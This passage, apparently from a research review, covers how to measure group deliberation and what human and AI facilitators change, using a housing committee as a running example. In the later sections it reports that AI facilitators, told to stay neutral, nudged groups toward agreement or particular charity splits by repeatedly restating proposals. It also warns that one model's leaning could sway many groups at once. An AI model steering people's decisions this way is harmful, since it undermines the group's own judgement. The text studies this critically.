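| Amina and Joan | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tom and Joan | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 0.4. Amina and Joan disagree about both the considerations and the options, but they barely lower the score because their disagreement about the repair reflects a disagreement about what matters. Tom and Joan lower it the most because they share many concerns but rank the options in unrelated ways, so at least one of them may not have thought through what those concerns imply. If a discussion raised the correlation between their rankings of the options to 0.4, the group's DRI would rise to 0.73, even though Amina and Joan would still disagree as much as before.

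In a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before they met, the jurors had agreed more about the considerations than about what to do, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to polarising political campaigns. Niemeyer and colleagues studied 19 forums, and the score rose in 16 of them. They estimate that deliberation raised individuals' scores by about 0.12 on average, so the Daintree rise was unusually large.

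A positive score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) doesn't necessarily show that anyone has reasoned. In Veri's simulations, random answers produced an average DRI of 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. Those simulations compared two halves of a group, so the figures don't apply directly to pairs of people. A rough calculation gives a DRI between 0.1 and 0.2 for pairs who rate 30 statements and rank five options at random, and about 0.4 if they rank ten options.

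Veri proposes a correction for pairs whose two correlations are both close to zero, but the formula seems to contain a mistake. As written, the formula shrinks the distance for these pairs, which would raise the DRI, whereas Veri reports that the correction lowers it. A permutation test is a safer check, since it estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the group's. Umbelino and Veri (2026) provide one in *deliberr*, a free software package.

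A statement-drafting tool could raise the DRI by spelling out which option follows from which concern. Members who adopted its account would give consistent answers without having reasoned through the issue themselves. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that information alone can raise the score somewhat. They also concede that people could conceivably absorb an expert's framework, though they found no sign of this in their forums. A withdrawal test should therefore use an issue that the group has not discussed with the tool.

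That requirement means every new issue needs a new survey. Researchers have traditionally drawn the statements from long interviews and large-scale analysis of the media, according to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025). That is too much work for a small dispute, such as one about a lift. The *deliberr* package includes the surveys from earlier forums, so groups willing to discuss one of those public issues could reuse them.

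### Setting a problem with a right answer

A hidden-profile task can establish whether a group decided well, which neither index can do. The group can reach the right decision only if members share facts that each holds alone. In Córdova and colleagues' version, groups of three chose among three job candidates. Everyone saw four of each candidate's ten attributes, and each member also saw two that nobody else did. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's information pointed to a different person.

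Córdova and colleagues scored a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. They also counted how many of the private facts about that candidate came up, and how often people repeated facts that everyone already had. Groups tend to talk about what they all know, so both counts help explain why a group succeeded or failed.

Because only unanimous groups can be scored as correct, an AI mediator could raise the score just by getting people to agree. A group that agreed on one of three candidates at random would be right a third of the time, while a group that split would always be marked wrong. In the experiment, groups with an AI facilitator were more likely to vote unanimously. When the facilitator messaged members privately, groups chose correctly more often than groups without help. But they revealed an average of 1.9 private facts about the right candidate, compared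 with 1.7 in the unaided groups, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Recording each member's choice separately, along with the private facts revealed, makes it easier to tell whether a group reasoned well or was just pushed to agree.

The housing committee could run a version with three invented roofing firms, splitting its twelve members into four groups of three. It would need new firms each time. People who have done one of these tasks also know to ask what the others have been told, so the comparison groups need the same number of attempts. The task involves no conflict of values, so members might pool facts about roofers perfectly and still handle the disagreement between Amina and Joan badly.

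### Counting who speaks

The simplest measure of equal participation is the variance in the number of times each person speaks. Suppose that Amina speaks 12 times, Tom 6 times and Joan 3 times. The average is 7, and they differ from it by 5, −1 and −4. The squares of these differences are 25, 1 and 16, and their average, 14, is the variance. If each person had spoken 7 times, the variance would be 0.

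However, variance grows with the length of the meeting. If the same three people had talked for twice as long in the same proportions, the variance would have been 56. Meetings of different lengths can be compared by dividing the square root of the variance by the average number of turns per person, which gives 0.53 in both cases. Counting words is also useful, because "I agree" counts as one turn, just as a two-minute explanation does.

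A live AI facilitator can even out speaking turns by calling on whoever has been quiet. This may be fairer, but the other members no longer have to notice who is quiet, and turns may become unequal again without the tool. Perfect equality isn't always the aim. If Amina is the only person who has spoken to the fourth-floor tenants, she ought to say more about them. How included people say they feel also doesn't always match the number of turns they took.

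### Asking for the other side's arguments

Argument range is the number of different arguments a person can state for a position they reject. If Joan opposes fixing the lift first, for example, researchers can ask her to write down the best reasons for doing it. Two people who don't know which groups used the AI tool then count the different reasons she gives. Asking her to rate her own understanding would be quicker but much less informative, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand an issue.

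This simple count is a suggestion, not an established test. The nearest published measure comes from Ravi and colleagues, who scored the policy proposals students wrote on their practice platform. Their scoring, which drew partly on the DQI, included whether a proposal acknowledged other perspectives. They wanted to distinguish proposals that engaged with opposing views from those that were merely agreeable.

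An AI mediator's summary can increase the number of arguments people give on a test by giving them a list to remember. Someone whose group discussed fixing a lift might recite four reasons for fixing it but be unable to think of one on any other subject. The test therefore needs a topic the group hasn't already discussed with the mediator.

### Why agreement and satisfaction mislead

Agreement is easy to measure, and groups often want it. But a group can agree because its members have reasoned together, because they are tired, because one of them is intimidating, or because a tool has drafted a paragraph they find acceptable. Agreement can also fall for a good reason, as when members who thought they wanted the same thing discover that they don't. Niemeyer and colleagues treat this clarification as an achievement of deliberation.

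Schmidt and Bjork's findings about practice schedules suggest that satisfaction is also a poor measure of a group's ability to deliberate. Córdova and colleagues found that participants rated an AI facilitator that addressed the whole group as more usable than one that messaged them privately, but groups chose the right candidate equally often with either one.

### Using a language model to score transcripts

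Coding thousands of messages by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Li and colleagues had the model Gemma score 10,486 messages three times each and combined the results. They then compared Gemma's total DQI scores for individual messages with those from a second model, Gemini, and from human raters. For the human comparison, three people rated each of 108 messages.

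| Comparison | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|
| Gemma with itself, on repeated runs | 0.88 |
| Gemma with Gemini | 0.77 |
| Gemma with human raters | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.70 is fairly good, but Gemma and the human raters came within one point of each other on only 48% of the messages that both considered relevant. Agreement also varied widely by category, with correlations of 0.74 for level of justification, 0.49 for respect for counterarguments and 0.05 for respect for groups. In that last category the two gave identical scores 73% of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement because most messages get the same score. Anyone using a model to score messages should therefore check it against human coders in each category and leave out any category where it fails.

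Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both may rely on the same surface features. Flechtner cites research in which models acting as judges agreed for this reason and missed differences in substance. This could distort a withdrawal test. After months with an AI mediator, members may have picked up phrases like "I hear your concern", and a model might give them higher scores for using such phrases whether or not they had listened.

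Researchers must also remove text written by the AI before they calculate a group's score. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human deliberation on procedural measures like those in the DQI, but their DRI gains were small. AI text can therefore score well on discourse quality without much shared reasoning behind it. If a committee's members post ten messages that average 6 points and its live AI facilitator posts five that average 12, the overall average is 8, even though the members' own messages average 6.

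Coders may still need to read the AI's posts to judge people's replies to them. But the posts also show which groups had the tool, and knowing this may influence the scoring. Unassisted meetings avoid both problems, as long as nobody pastes in text from a chatbot.

### A small set for a withdrawal test

No group needs all of these measures, and using many makes it likely that one will change by chance. Three measures, all taken without the tool, are enough for most withdrawal tests.

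The behavioural measure should be the DQI, applied to a discussion of a new topic. Researchers should report level of justification, respect for counterarguments and constructive politics separately, because in a total score a gain in one can offset a loss in another. They can also use the same transcript to count the messages in which members ask for information or coordinate the decision. This count matters as much as the DQI for the housing committee, since its audit found that members would get no practice in keeping a discussion on track.

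A hidden-profile task provides an outcome measure with a known right answer. The score should include the group's decision, each member's own choice, and the number of private facts members reveal.

The remaining measure is members' willingness to keep holding discussions without the tool. A group may still have its skills but find unassisted meetings so tiresome that it stops holding them. Researchers can offer members another unassisted discussion of a contested question and record how many turn up. This is better than asking whether they would come, because turning up takes an evening of their time. The housing committee has to meet anyway, so it could instead count how many members volunteer to lead the next discussion.

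The DRI is worth adding when many groups discuss the same public issue and a survey already exists. Speaking turns take almost no effort to count, and measuring argument range takes about ten minutes per person, so a group can include either measure if its audit identifies a risk in that area.

The three main results shouldn't be combined into a single score, because a group can do well on one and poorly on another. If groups that had the tool give fewer reasons than the comparison groups but do equally well on the hidden-profile task, they probably still share facts and need practice in justifying their views. If they do well on both but few people come back, more training in argument is unlikely to help.

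## What human facilitation does for groups, and what lasts after it ends

Human facilitators do much of what a live AI facilitator does, and researchers have studied them for longer. Experiments give a fair idea of what a facilitator changes during a discussion, though some of the effects are small. Researchers know much less about what a group keeps after the facilitator leaves. In follow-up studies, they have mostly asked people about their opinions, interest in politics and votes, and have rarely examined whether anyone deliberates better.

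### Who does the talking

In 2002 several hundred people spent two weeks discussing online how New York should rebuild after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The organisers disagreed about how much a facilitator should do, so they ran an experiment, which *Facilitation and Inclusive Deliberation* (Trénel, 2009) analyses. Half of the 26 groups had only basic facilitation. An email announced each new topic, and a facilitator stepped in if a quarrel threatened to disrupt the discussion, which seldom happened. The other half also had a professional who tried to balance participation, keep the tone respectful, and clarify and summarise what people wrote.

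Trénel looked at the most active quarter of the people in each group, who wrote about 80% of the messages. Women made up a smaller share of these active members than of everyone who had registered when facilitation was basic, but not with a professional facilitator. The pattern was similar for non-white participants and for people with less education or lower incomes, but the difference between the two kinds of facilitation could have been due to chance for these groups. Trénel's tentative explanation is that women told stories almost twice as often as men, and that the professionals made people who argue through stories feel more welcome.

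Every group had some facilitation, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without any. Counting messages also doesn't show whether anyone paid attention to them. Facilitators can only help people who turn up, and women were already underrepresented among those who registered. Non-white New Yorkers were even more underrepresented.

### Whether like-minded people become more extreme

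When people who already agree discuss an issue, their opinions tend to become more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarisation and offer two main explanations. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they can win approval by going a little further than everyone else. A facilitator might counter both tendencies by asking the group to look for flaws in its own arguments.

Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018, *Samtal om svenskan*) tested this in Finland in 2014 with a dispute about Swedish, an official language that few Finns speak at home but all Finnish-speaking pupils have to study. They used a survey to sort Finnish speakers into camps for and against the status of Swedish, leaving out people in the middle. They then randomly assigned 187 people to one of two kinds of two-hour discussion within their own camp. In one kind, a facilitator upheld rules about listening,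 giving reasons and letting everyone speak. The other had no rules, and the facilitator sat in silence.

The table shows how opinions changed on a scale from 0 to 14, where a higher score is more favourable to Swedish.

| Camp | With rules and an active facilitator | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | −0.03 | +0.37 |

Both camps moved further in the direction they already leaned when they had no facilitators, whereas with facilitators the opponents softened and the supporters hardly moved. Across both camps, the difference was about half a point on a 14-point scale, so the facilitators prevented a drift that was small to begin with. Lindell and colleagues also tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, which makes it easier for a small difference to count as significant. Under the more usual two-sided test, the difference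 would be significant for the two camps together but not for either camp alone.

Strandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, reach the same conclusion from the same experiment, so their article isn't independent confirmation. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2021), in *Disagreement and Deliberation*, used that experiment to examine how participants felt about the discussion, with questions on whether everyone had an equal chance to be heard and whether anyone had provoked others. Average satisfaction was about 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rules and facilitator made no significant difference to it, even though opinions drifted further in the groups without them.

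Other evidence is consistent with the Finnish result but does not show what a facilitator contributes. Grönlund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on immigration in which every group had rules and a facilitator, and even the like-minded groups did not polarise. *Deliberative Distortions* covers 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small facilitated groups and questions experts. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, groups did not routinely polarise or move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. But these events also supply balanced briefings and usually mix people who disagree, and either could account for the result.

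The Finnish experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the facilitator either, because groups got both or neither. The distinction matters because a group can keep the rules after the facilitator leaves.

### Facilitators with opinions

Some facilitators have a stake in the matter under discussion. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* reports that one of its authors attended meetings that helped set the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw facilitators interrupt, shout at and even threaten participants to get the result they wanted.

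Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested a far milder kind of influence. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale discussed how the course should assess their writing, in 24 small groups led by graduate students. They then held a vote that was binding on the whole class. The students did not know they were in an experiment. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some facilitators to read out three neutral remarks, and others to read out three remarks in favour of one option and to nod or shake their heads as students spoke.

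In groups with neutral facilitators, 17% of students voted for the less popular option, a long final paper. Support was about 20 percentage points higher where the facilitator argued for the long paper. Facilitators who argued for the option most students already preferred raised its support by about 14 points, though that estimate is less certain. The groups then discussed exams, and again a facilitator who backed the unpopular option shifted about 20% of the vote. Afterwards the facilitators complained that the script had paralysed them and left them unable to influence anyone.

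The scripted remarks contained arguments as well as an endorsement, so some students may have changed their minds because they heard a good reason, as people in a deliberation should. But the facilitator's authority may also have swayed them, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Spada and Vreeland also review a study of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, whose organisers assigned facilitators at random. Differences between facilitators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions. Another study in their review compared active and passive facilitators, all of whom kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' views on policy. Together, these results suggest that facilitators can be quite active without steering a group's conclusion, but that they can steer it by giving even a brief opinion.

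Spada and Vreeland also tested a speaking rule by itself. In randomly chosen groups, nobody could talk for more than a minute at a time, or speak twice until everyone had spoken once. In the discussion about writing, this rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, regardless of what the facilitator said. It had no detectable effect in the discussion about exams, where almost nobody held the minority view to begin with. One positive result out of two is weak evidence, but the rule takes no skill to run, and the housing committee would need only a timer to adopt it.

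### What people still have a year later

People have long hoped that taking part in deliberation makes better citizens. John Stuart Mill called institutions such as juries and town meetings "schools of public spirit". To find out whether this education lasts, researchers have to follow up with participants long after the event.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up on a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019 they brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend. The participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in facilitated groups of about 13, and questioned experts. A comparison group of 844 people from the same national survey panel did not attend but answered essentially the same questionnaires.

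Before the weekend, 26 of the proposals sharply divided Democratic and Republican participants. By the end, the two groups' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Ten months later, participants had returned most of the way to their original views, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared them with people who had stayed at home. The researchers don't see this as a failure of the event, because its purpose was to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh.

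Political interest lasted longer. When Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants again the following year, the participants were following the presidential campaign more closely than the comparison group and were more inclined to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They had also become better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They hadn't improved on that question by the end of the weekend, so they presumably learned the answer on their own afterward.

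The groups' voting preferences also differed. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the comparison group. That is a large gap to attribute to one weekend, and the groups may have differed from the start, especially as only the participants had agreed to travel to Dallas. To check, Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model of how people in the comparison group intended to vote, based on their earlier characteristics, including their party and their opinion of each candidate. The model predicted most participants' choices well. Its errors were concentrated among those with moderate or slightly left-leaning views, who supported Biden more often than it predicted. This makes a simple difference in background a less likely explanation, though the model could only account for measured characteristics.

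Jury service also seems to have a lasting effect on political participation. Fishkin and colleagues recount earlier studies which found that serving on a jury that reached a verdict made people more likely to vote afterwards. DemocracyNext cites research in which people who had taken part in deliberative events talked more about politics with their families and colleagues.

None of these outcomes measures skill at deliberating. Someone can follow a campaign closely and vote in every election but still talk over others in a meeting. Frequent conversations about politics might give people useful practice, but nobody in these studies scored the conversations. The effects also can't be attributed to facilitation alone, because events like the weekend in Dallas also included briefings, experts and new acquaintances.

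### Evidence about lasting skill

Niemeyer and colleagues used the DRI to compare 19 forums. Of the conditions they examined, group building made the biggest difference to how much a group's reasoning improved, especially when the issue was complex, which is relevant to how facilitators should spend their time. In group building, participants agree on norms for deliberating before they get far into the issue. This may help them deliberate later without a facilitator, because members who have agreed on norms can in principle enforce them without help. But the forums differed in many ways, and the study measured reasoning at the end of each forum, not months later.

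The best-known long-term follow-up of people who learned to deliberate comes from Wake Forest University. Starting in 2001, Katy Harriger and Jill McMillan taught about thirty students, known as the Democracy Fellows, over their four years of college. The students practised deliberating in class and helped organise deliberations on campus and in the local community. A decade after graduation, former Fellows said they still used what they had learned, for instance when handling disagreements at work.

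The former Fellows' accounts are closer to evidence of lasting skill than anything in the voting studies, and the long training makes a lasting effect plausible. But the group is small, its members are reporting on themselves, and students who sign up for four years of deliberation were probably keen on it already. An observer could test whether the Fellows are better at deliberating by scoring them and their classmates in the same discussion.

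The Fellows also practiced some of the facilitator's work themselves, which most participants in facilitated events never do. The New York residents who had a professional facilitator for two weeks may have had fairer discussions, but they had little reason to learn how the facilitator achieved this.

### When the facilitator leaves

The closest precedent for a group that depends on a meeting tool comes from business. In the 1990s some organisations installed group support systems, software that let everyone in a meeting type ideas at the same time, often anonymously, then sort them and vote on them. In trials, people could be much more productive with these systems than without them. But it was hard to predict how each function would affect a discussion, so organisations usually hired an expert facilitator to run the software.

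In 2003 Robert Briggs, Gert-Jan de Vreede and Jay Nunamaker argued that this arrangement was why the software had spread so slowly. Expert facilitators tended not to stay long, and when they left, the software often fell out of use. They proposed collaboration engineering, in which an expert designs a process for one recurring task and teaches ordinary staff to run it. The expert builds the process from short scripts called thinkLets. Each script specifies which function to use, how to set it up and what to say to the group to get one predictable result, such as a long list of ideas or a short list of the best ones.

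The housing committee could use the same approach without any software. One member would read out set questions from a card and wait for the answers. That member wouldn't need to be able to handle every kind of quarrel, so a different person could do it each month.

The evidence for this account of dependence is weaker than it first appears. Briggs, de Vreede and Nunamaker drew on experience in organisations and a theory of technology adoption to explain why organisations stopped using meeting software. An organisation that abandons the software may still run meetings as well as it did before buying it. Only something like a withdrawal test could show whether its staff had become less able to do so. The remedy has a related limitation, because staff who can run one scripted process no longer need the expert but may still need the script.

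Software can also fail to catch on when no expert has left. In *An Online Environment for Democratic Deliberation*, Davies and colleagues (2009) describe Deme, a free platform they built for community groups to discuss documents and make decisions online. About a dozen groups used it regularly in the year after its 2004 release. Most new users found the interface confusing, which held back adoption, and members of the first test group kept using their old email list alongside it. So a group may give up a meeting tool for reasons that have little to do with who was running it.

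Davies and colleagues adopted the principle that a platform should not take away capabilities a group already had. They were thinking mainly of practical matters such as email, and they took care to preserve existing ways of communicating. The principle also applies to skills, but it is harder to follow because members may take a year to notice that nobody summarises discussions any more, whereas they notice at once if they can't send an email.

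### What to expect of an AI facilitator

Evidence from human facilitation suggests that an AI facilitator that only announces the next topic and deals with abuse will probably do little for quieter members while it is running, because this is basic facilitation. Trénel observes that basic facilitation is cheap and easy to automate, which makes it tempting. The evidence also suggests that asking people to examine their own side's arguments may restrain a like-minded group a little during the discussion. Finding out whether either approach works as well when the prompts come from a program requires experiments with AI.

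An AI facilitator that hints at a preference could shift votes, as the graduate students at Yale did with three sentences and a nod. At a large scale, this could matter more with AI than with human facilitators. Spada and Vreeland assigned facilitators to both sides, and their influence did not change the class's final decisions. Across a thousand groups, the leanings of different human facilitators might also partly cancel out, but if every group used the same model, even a slight leaning could push them all the same way.

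Predictions about what happens after the tool is removed are much less certain. If an AI-facilitated event is absorbing enough, its participants may stay more interested in politics even after their opinions drift back, as happened after Dallas. But that interest wouldn't show whether the housing committee's members could run a good meeting without the tool. None of the studies of human facilitators included a withdrawal test, so the evidence doesn't even show whether the effect on skill is more likely to be positive or negative.

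The meeting software case may also be a poor guide to how dependence on AI would develop. Organisations discovered their dependence because experts were scarce and eventually left. An AI facilitator costs little and can attend every meeting for years, so a committee could lose the ability to manage without it and might not find out until the subscription lapses or the members have to settle something outside a meeting.

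The Democracy Fellows and the thinkLets suggest which kinds of help are worth testing for a lasting benefit. In both cases, ordinary participants took over part of the facilitator's job while someone was still there to teach them. An AI facilitator could hand over part of its job in the same way, by giving one member a question to ask the group. Removing such help in stages, known as fading, would then give the committee regular evidence of what its members can do without it.

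## What AI facilitators change while they are in the discussion

AI facilitators can get people to share more of what they know, and in one experiment they greatly increased the number of groups that made the right choice. In other experiments, groups chose no better with an AI facilitator, although many participants liked having one. The results depend on the task and on what the facilitator does during the discussion.

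### How the program decides when to post

A chatbot talking to one person replies when that person stops. A group chat has no such moment, so a live AI facilitator needs a rule for when to post. Córdova and colleagues built theirs from two separate requests to the same language model, GPT-5:

1. Every ten seconds, the program checks the chat for new messages.
2. If there is one, the model reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. The three are a summary, a nudge to someone who has said little, and a devil's advocate message that argues for an option the group is neglecting.
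3. The program compares the highest score with a threshold of 70. If the score is 70 or lower, it posts nothing.
4. If the score is higher, a second request to the model produces a message of up to 75 words.
5. The program checks the chat again. If someone has posted in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

The model scores a summary higher when people are discussing several things at once, a nudge higher when someone has been silent for eight to ten messages, and the devil's advocate higher when everybody agrees quickly and nobody has objected. Suppose Joan and Tom have been arguing about the roof in the housing committee's chat for ten messages, and Luis has written nothing. The model might score a summary at 55, a nudge at 85 and the devil's advocate at 20, and the program would invite Luis to comment. If the nudge had scored 70, the program would have posted nothing.

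Córdova and colleagues checked the threshold in pilot conversations but ran the experiment with only that one. If a committee lowered it to 40, its members would get more summaries and have fewer chances to notice for themselves that they needed one.

The researchers tested two versions of the AI facilitator, one that posted to the whole group and one that messaged each member privately. Neither had access to the job candidates' ratings, but the group version's instructions listed which member had information on which subject. In an ordinary meeting, the chair might know who has what information, but an AI program added to the meeting usually wouldn't.

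### More right answers in a hiring task

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate in the hidden-profile task. With either version of the facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with a facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true effect could be slight or very large.

When the facilitator addressed the whole group, people revealed somewhat more of what they alone knew. Those groups revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups that received private messages revealed hardly any more than unaided groups, but they chose correctly as often as the groups addressed as a whole, so sharing private facts may not fully explain the facilitator's effect.

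Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to single out the right candidate. At least two members had in 39% of facilitated groups and 39% of unaided groups. Among these groups, 75% voted correctly with a facilitator and 50% without one. Among the rest, 45% and 21% did. The facilitators therefore seem to have helped mainly by getting groups from what they knew to a unanimous vote, since only unanimous votes could count as correct. Some of the correct votes were probably lucky, because 6 of the 11 facilitated groups in which nobody had seen enough to single out the right candidate still chose that candidate.

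The summaries may also have contributed. The instructions for writing them called for a tally of each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, which determined the right choice, and nearly every participant saw at least one summary. The program didn't have the answer in advance, but once people had typed in enough facts, it could count the ratings for them. This is useful, but it also replaces counting that participants could do themselves.

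Members still did some of the organising themselves. When the program addressed the whole group, they wrote 54% more messages about how to reach a decision than unaided groups did, after adjusting for how much each group wrote. It is unknown whether they would have kept this up without the program. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could grow used to this kind of help and become less able to organise themselves.

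### More facts but no better choice

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five a different hidden-profile task, in which they had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. The facts about the cities included friendly residents and high humidity, and members had to decide for themselves how much each fact counted. Every member's set of facts made the same wrong city look best.

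The researchers randomly assigned each group to have no facilitator, a single opening message urging people to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the results provide little evidence about how AI compares with professional facilitators.

| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
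|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% |

Groups with the AI also mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that an average of 68% of the AI's messages in a discussion addressed a particular member, for example to point out that the group hadn't heard from them, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages.

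The differences in the last column of the table could easily be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group should have chosen if every good point it mentioned counted as +1 and every bad point as −1. By this measure, 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator had mentioned enough facts to favour the best city, but only 23% of them chose it. The figures for unaided groups were 60% and 31%. Groups seem to have given extra weight to facts about the city they had liked from the start, and prompting them for more facts did not change that.

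The opening message had little detectable effect. It is the closest thing in this experiment to the card of questions the housing committee might use, but it disappeared once the discussion began, whereas a card can stay on the table.

### Agreement about charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no right answer. In two experiments with 879 people in total, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to split a donation among three charities. Each group did this three times, with new charities each time. Their decisions helped determine how the researchers gave away $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence.

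In the larger experiment, each group had one round without AI, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as agreement without reasons. Agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the one that looked for problems. These differences could be due to chance. At least half of the discussions without AI ended in complete agreement, so a facilitator often had no room to increase it.

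### Why the results differ

| | Hiring | Host city | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a group | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| What members favoured beforehand | Three different candidates, one of them right | The same wrong city | Their own ways of splitting the money |
| How to find the right answer | Count the "exceptional" ratings | Weigh facts of different kinds | There isn't one |
| When the AI posted | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it | When the model's instructions called for it |

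Groups in the charity task had little room to improve, which helps explain the result there. It can't explain the host-city result, because more than two-thirds of the unaided groups chose the wrong city. The members' initial preferences explain that result better. Everyone in the host-city task arrived with the same wrong favourite and had little reason to question it, whereas members in the hiring task arrived with different favourites, one of them correct, which gave them a reason to compare what they knew.

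Groups also agreed more easily in the host-city task. Members' reports of what their group had decided matched in 254 of the 281 groups, so the AI could hardly have increased the number of correct choices just by producing more agreement. It may have done so in the hiring task.

Timing could also matter. The host-city facilitator posted on a fixed schedule, and its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Some participants found it disruptive or felt rushed. But the charity facilitators could choose when to post, and they made no detectable difference to agreement. None of these experiments varied timing while holding the task constant, and they used different models, so timing is the least certain of these explanations.

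The choice between the lift and the roof resembles the host-city task more than the hiring task. Members of the housing committee hold different facts, but they can't use a tally to decide how to weigh a stranded tenant against a damaged flat. Their decisions probably won't improve as much as the hiring decisions did.

### Who speaks and who feels included

In the larger charity experiment, each group of three participants sent an average of 15 messages in a round without AI and 14 in a round with either facilitator, which added about 4 of its own. In the smaller experiment, which compared three models and had no rounds without AI, the facilitators took up far more of the chat. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only a brief instruction to help the group agree, wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote 116.

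The AI also didn't make participation more equal. In the larger experiment, the variance in the number of messages per person was 2.2 without AI, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the problem-spotter. Yet participants preferred the facilitated rounds, and nearly 200 of them mentioned inclusivity when they explained why. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

That description goes somewhat further than their data. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they had felt, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The sense of greater inclusion comes from comments by people explaining a preference, not from the ratings everyone gave. A real gain can also be missing from message counts. If a facilitator asks Amina about the tenants on the fourth floor and repeats her answer to the group, she may get a better hearing without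 sending more messages.

In Alsobay and colleagues' study, by contrast, the AI brought more people into the discussion, but participants' ratings of how well they had been able to contribute were about the same in all four conditions. Some participants said the AI's prompts helped them join in, while others felt singled out. A committee that wants to know whether a tool includes people should therefore check the transcript as well as ask participants.

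### How a neutral facilitator can move a decision

The AI facilitators also seem to have changed where some of the charity money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotter, and 3.8 points less with the summariser, than they did without AI. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

Parisi and colleagues suspect that repetition was the cause. The facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed, which may have made an unusual proposal seem like the natural starting point. In one transcript from the smaller experiment, for example, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One suggested 40/40/20, and another suggested 50/50/0 but was happy to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, then kept asking the members about 50/50/0 until all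 three had accepted it. It also asked whether anybody wanted to keep a share for the orphans, and nobody did. All three had favoured the animal charities from the start, so they might have reached the same split without the facilitator.

Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. They base their explanation on reading transcripts, not on an experiment that varied how often the AI repeated a proposal. The shift also doesn't show that groups reasoned badly, since a summary might have led some people to reconsider for good reasons. But they would have missed the shift if they had looked only at how much the groups agreed.

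Graduate students at Yale moved votes by about 20 percentage points when they deliberately argued for the unpopular option. The shift in the charity experiment was much smaller, but nobody intended it, which makes it harder to guard against. A committee could reduce the risk by instructing its AI facilitator to ask for reasons but leave restating any figures to the members.

### A facilitator that learned to post less

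In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve AI facilitation by having a language model write its own rulebook. The model read transcripts of facilitated discussions, participants' ratings and the outcomes, then proposed rules. A second model, which the researchers had checked against human judges, compared the messages produced with each new version of the rulebook to those produced with the previous version. The program kept rules that helped and removed ones that repeatedly did harm.

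Many of the 53 rules in the final version limit when the facilitator posts and what it says. For example, it should stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, and wait when one member has just asked another a question. When it does post, it should usually ask one person one question. It should also avoid suggesting figures that could anchor the group's decision, which might reduce the kind of steering seen with the charities.

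The researchers tried the rulebook in 462 discussions and compared them with 432 earlier ones, in which the facilitator had followed instructions written by people. With the rulebook, the facilitator posted 24.7% fewer messages and 29.0% fewer words. Participants reported less friction (1.42, down from 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The task outcomes didn't change significantly, but the rates of agreement all fell slightly. In one task, the share of groups that agreed on a charity fell from 88% to 84%.

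The two studies had different participants, and those in the second expected less of AI facilitators beforehand. Every discussion also had an AI facilitator, so the comparison can't show whether the quieter facilitator was better than having none.

A quieter facilitator might give group members useful practice by leaving more of the facilitating to them. There is little sign that members wrote more to compensate. They sent an average of 5.9 messages each in the open-ended discussions, compared with 6.1 in the earlier study. They may have used those messages differently, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often members summarised the discussion or invited one another to speak.

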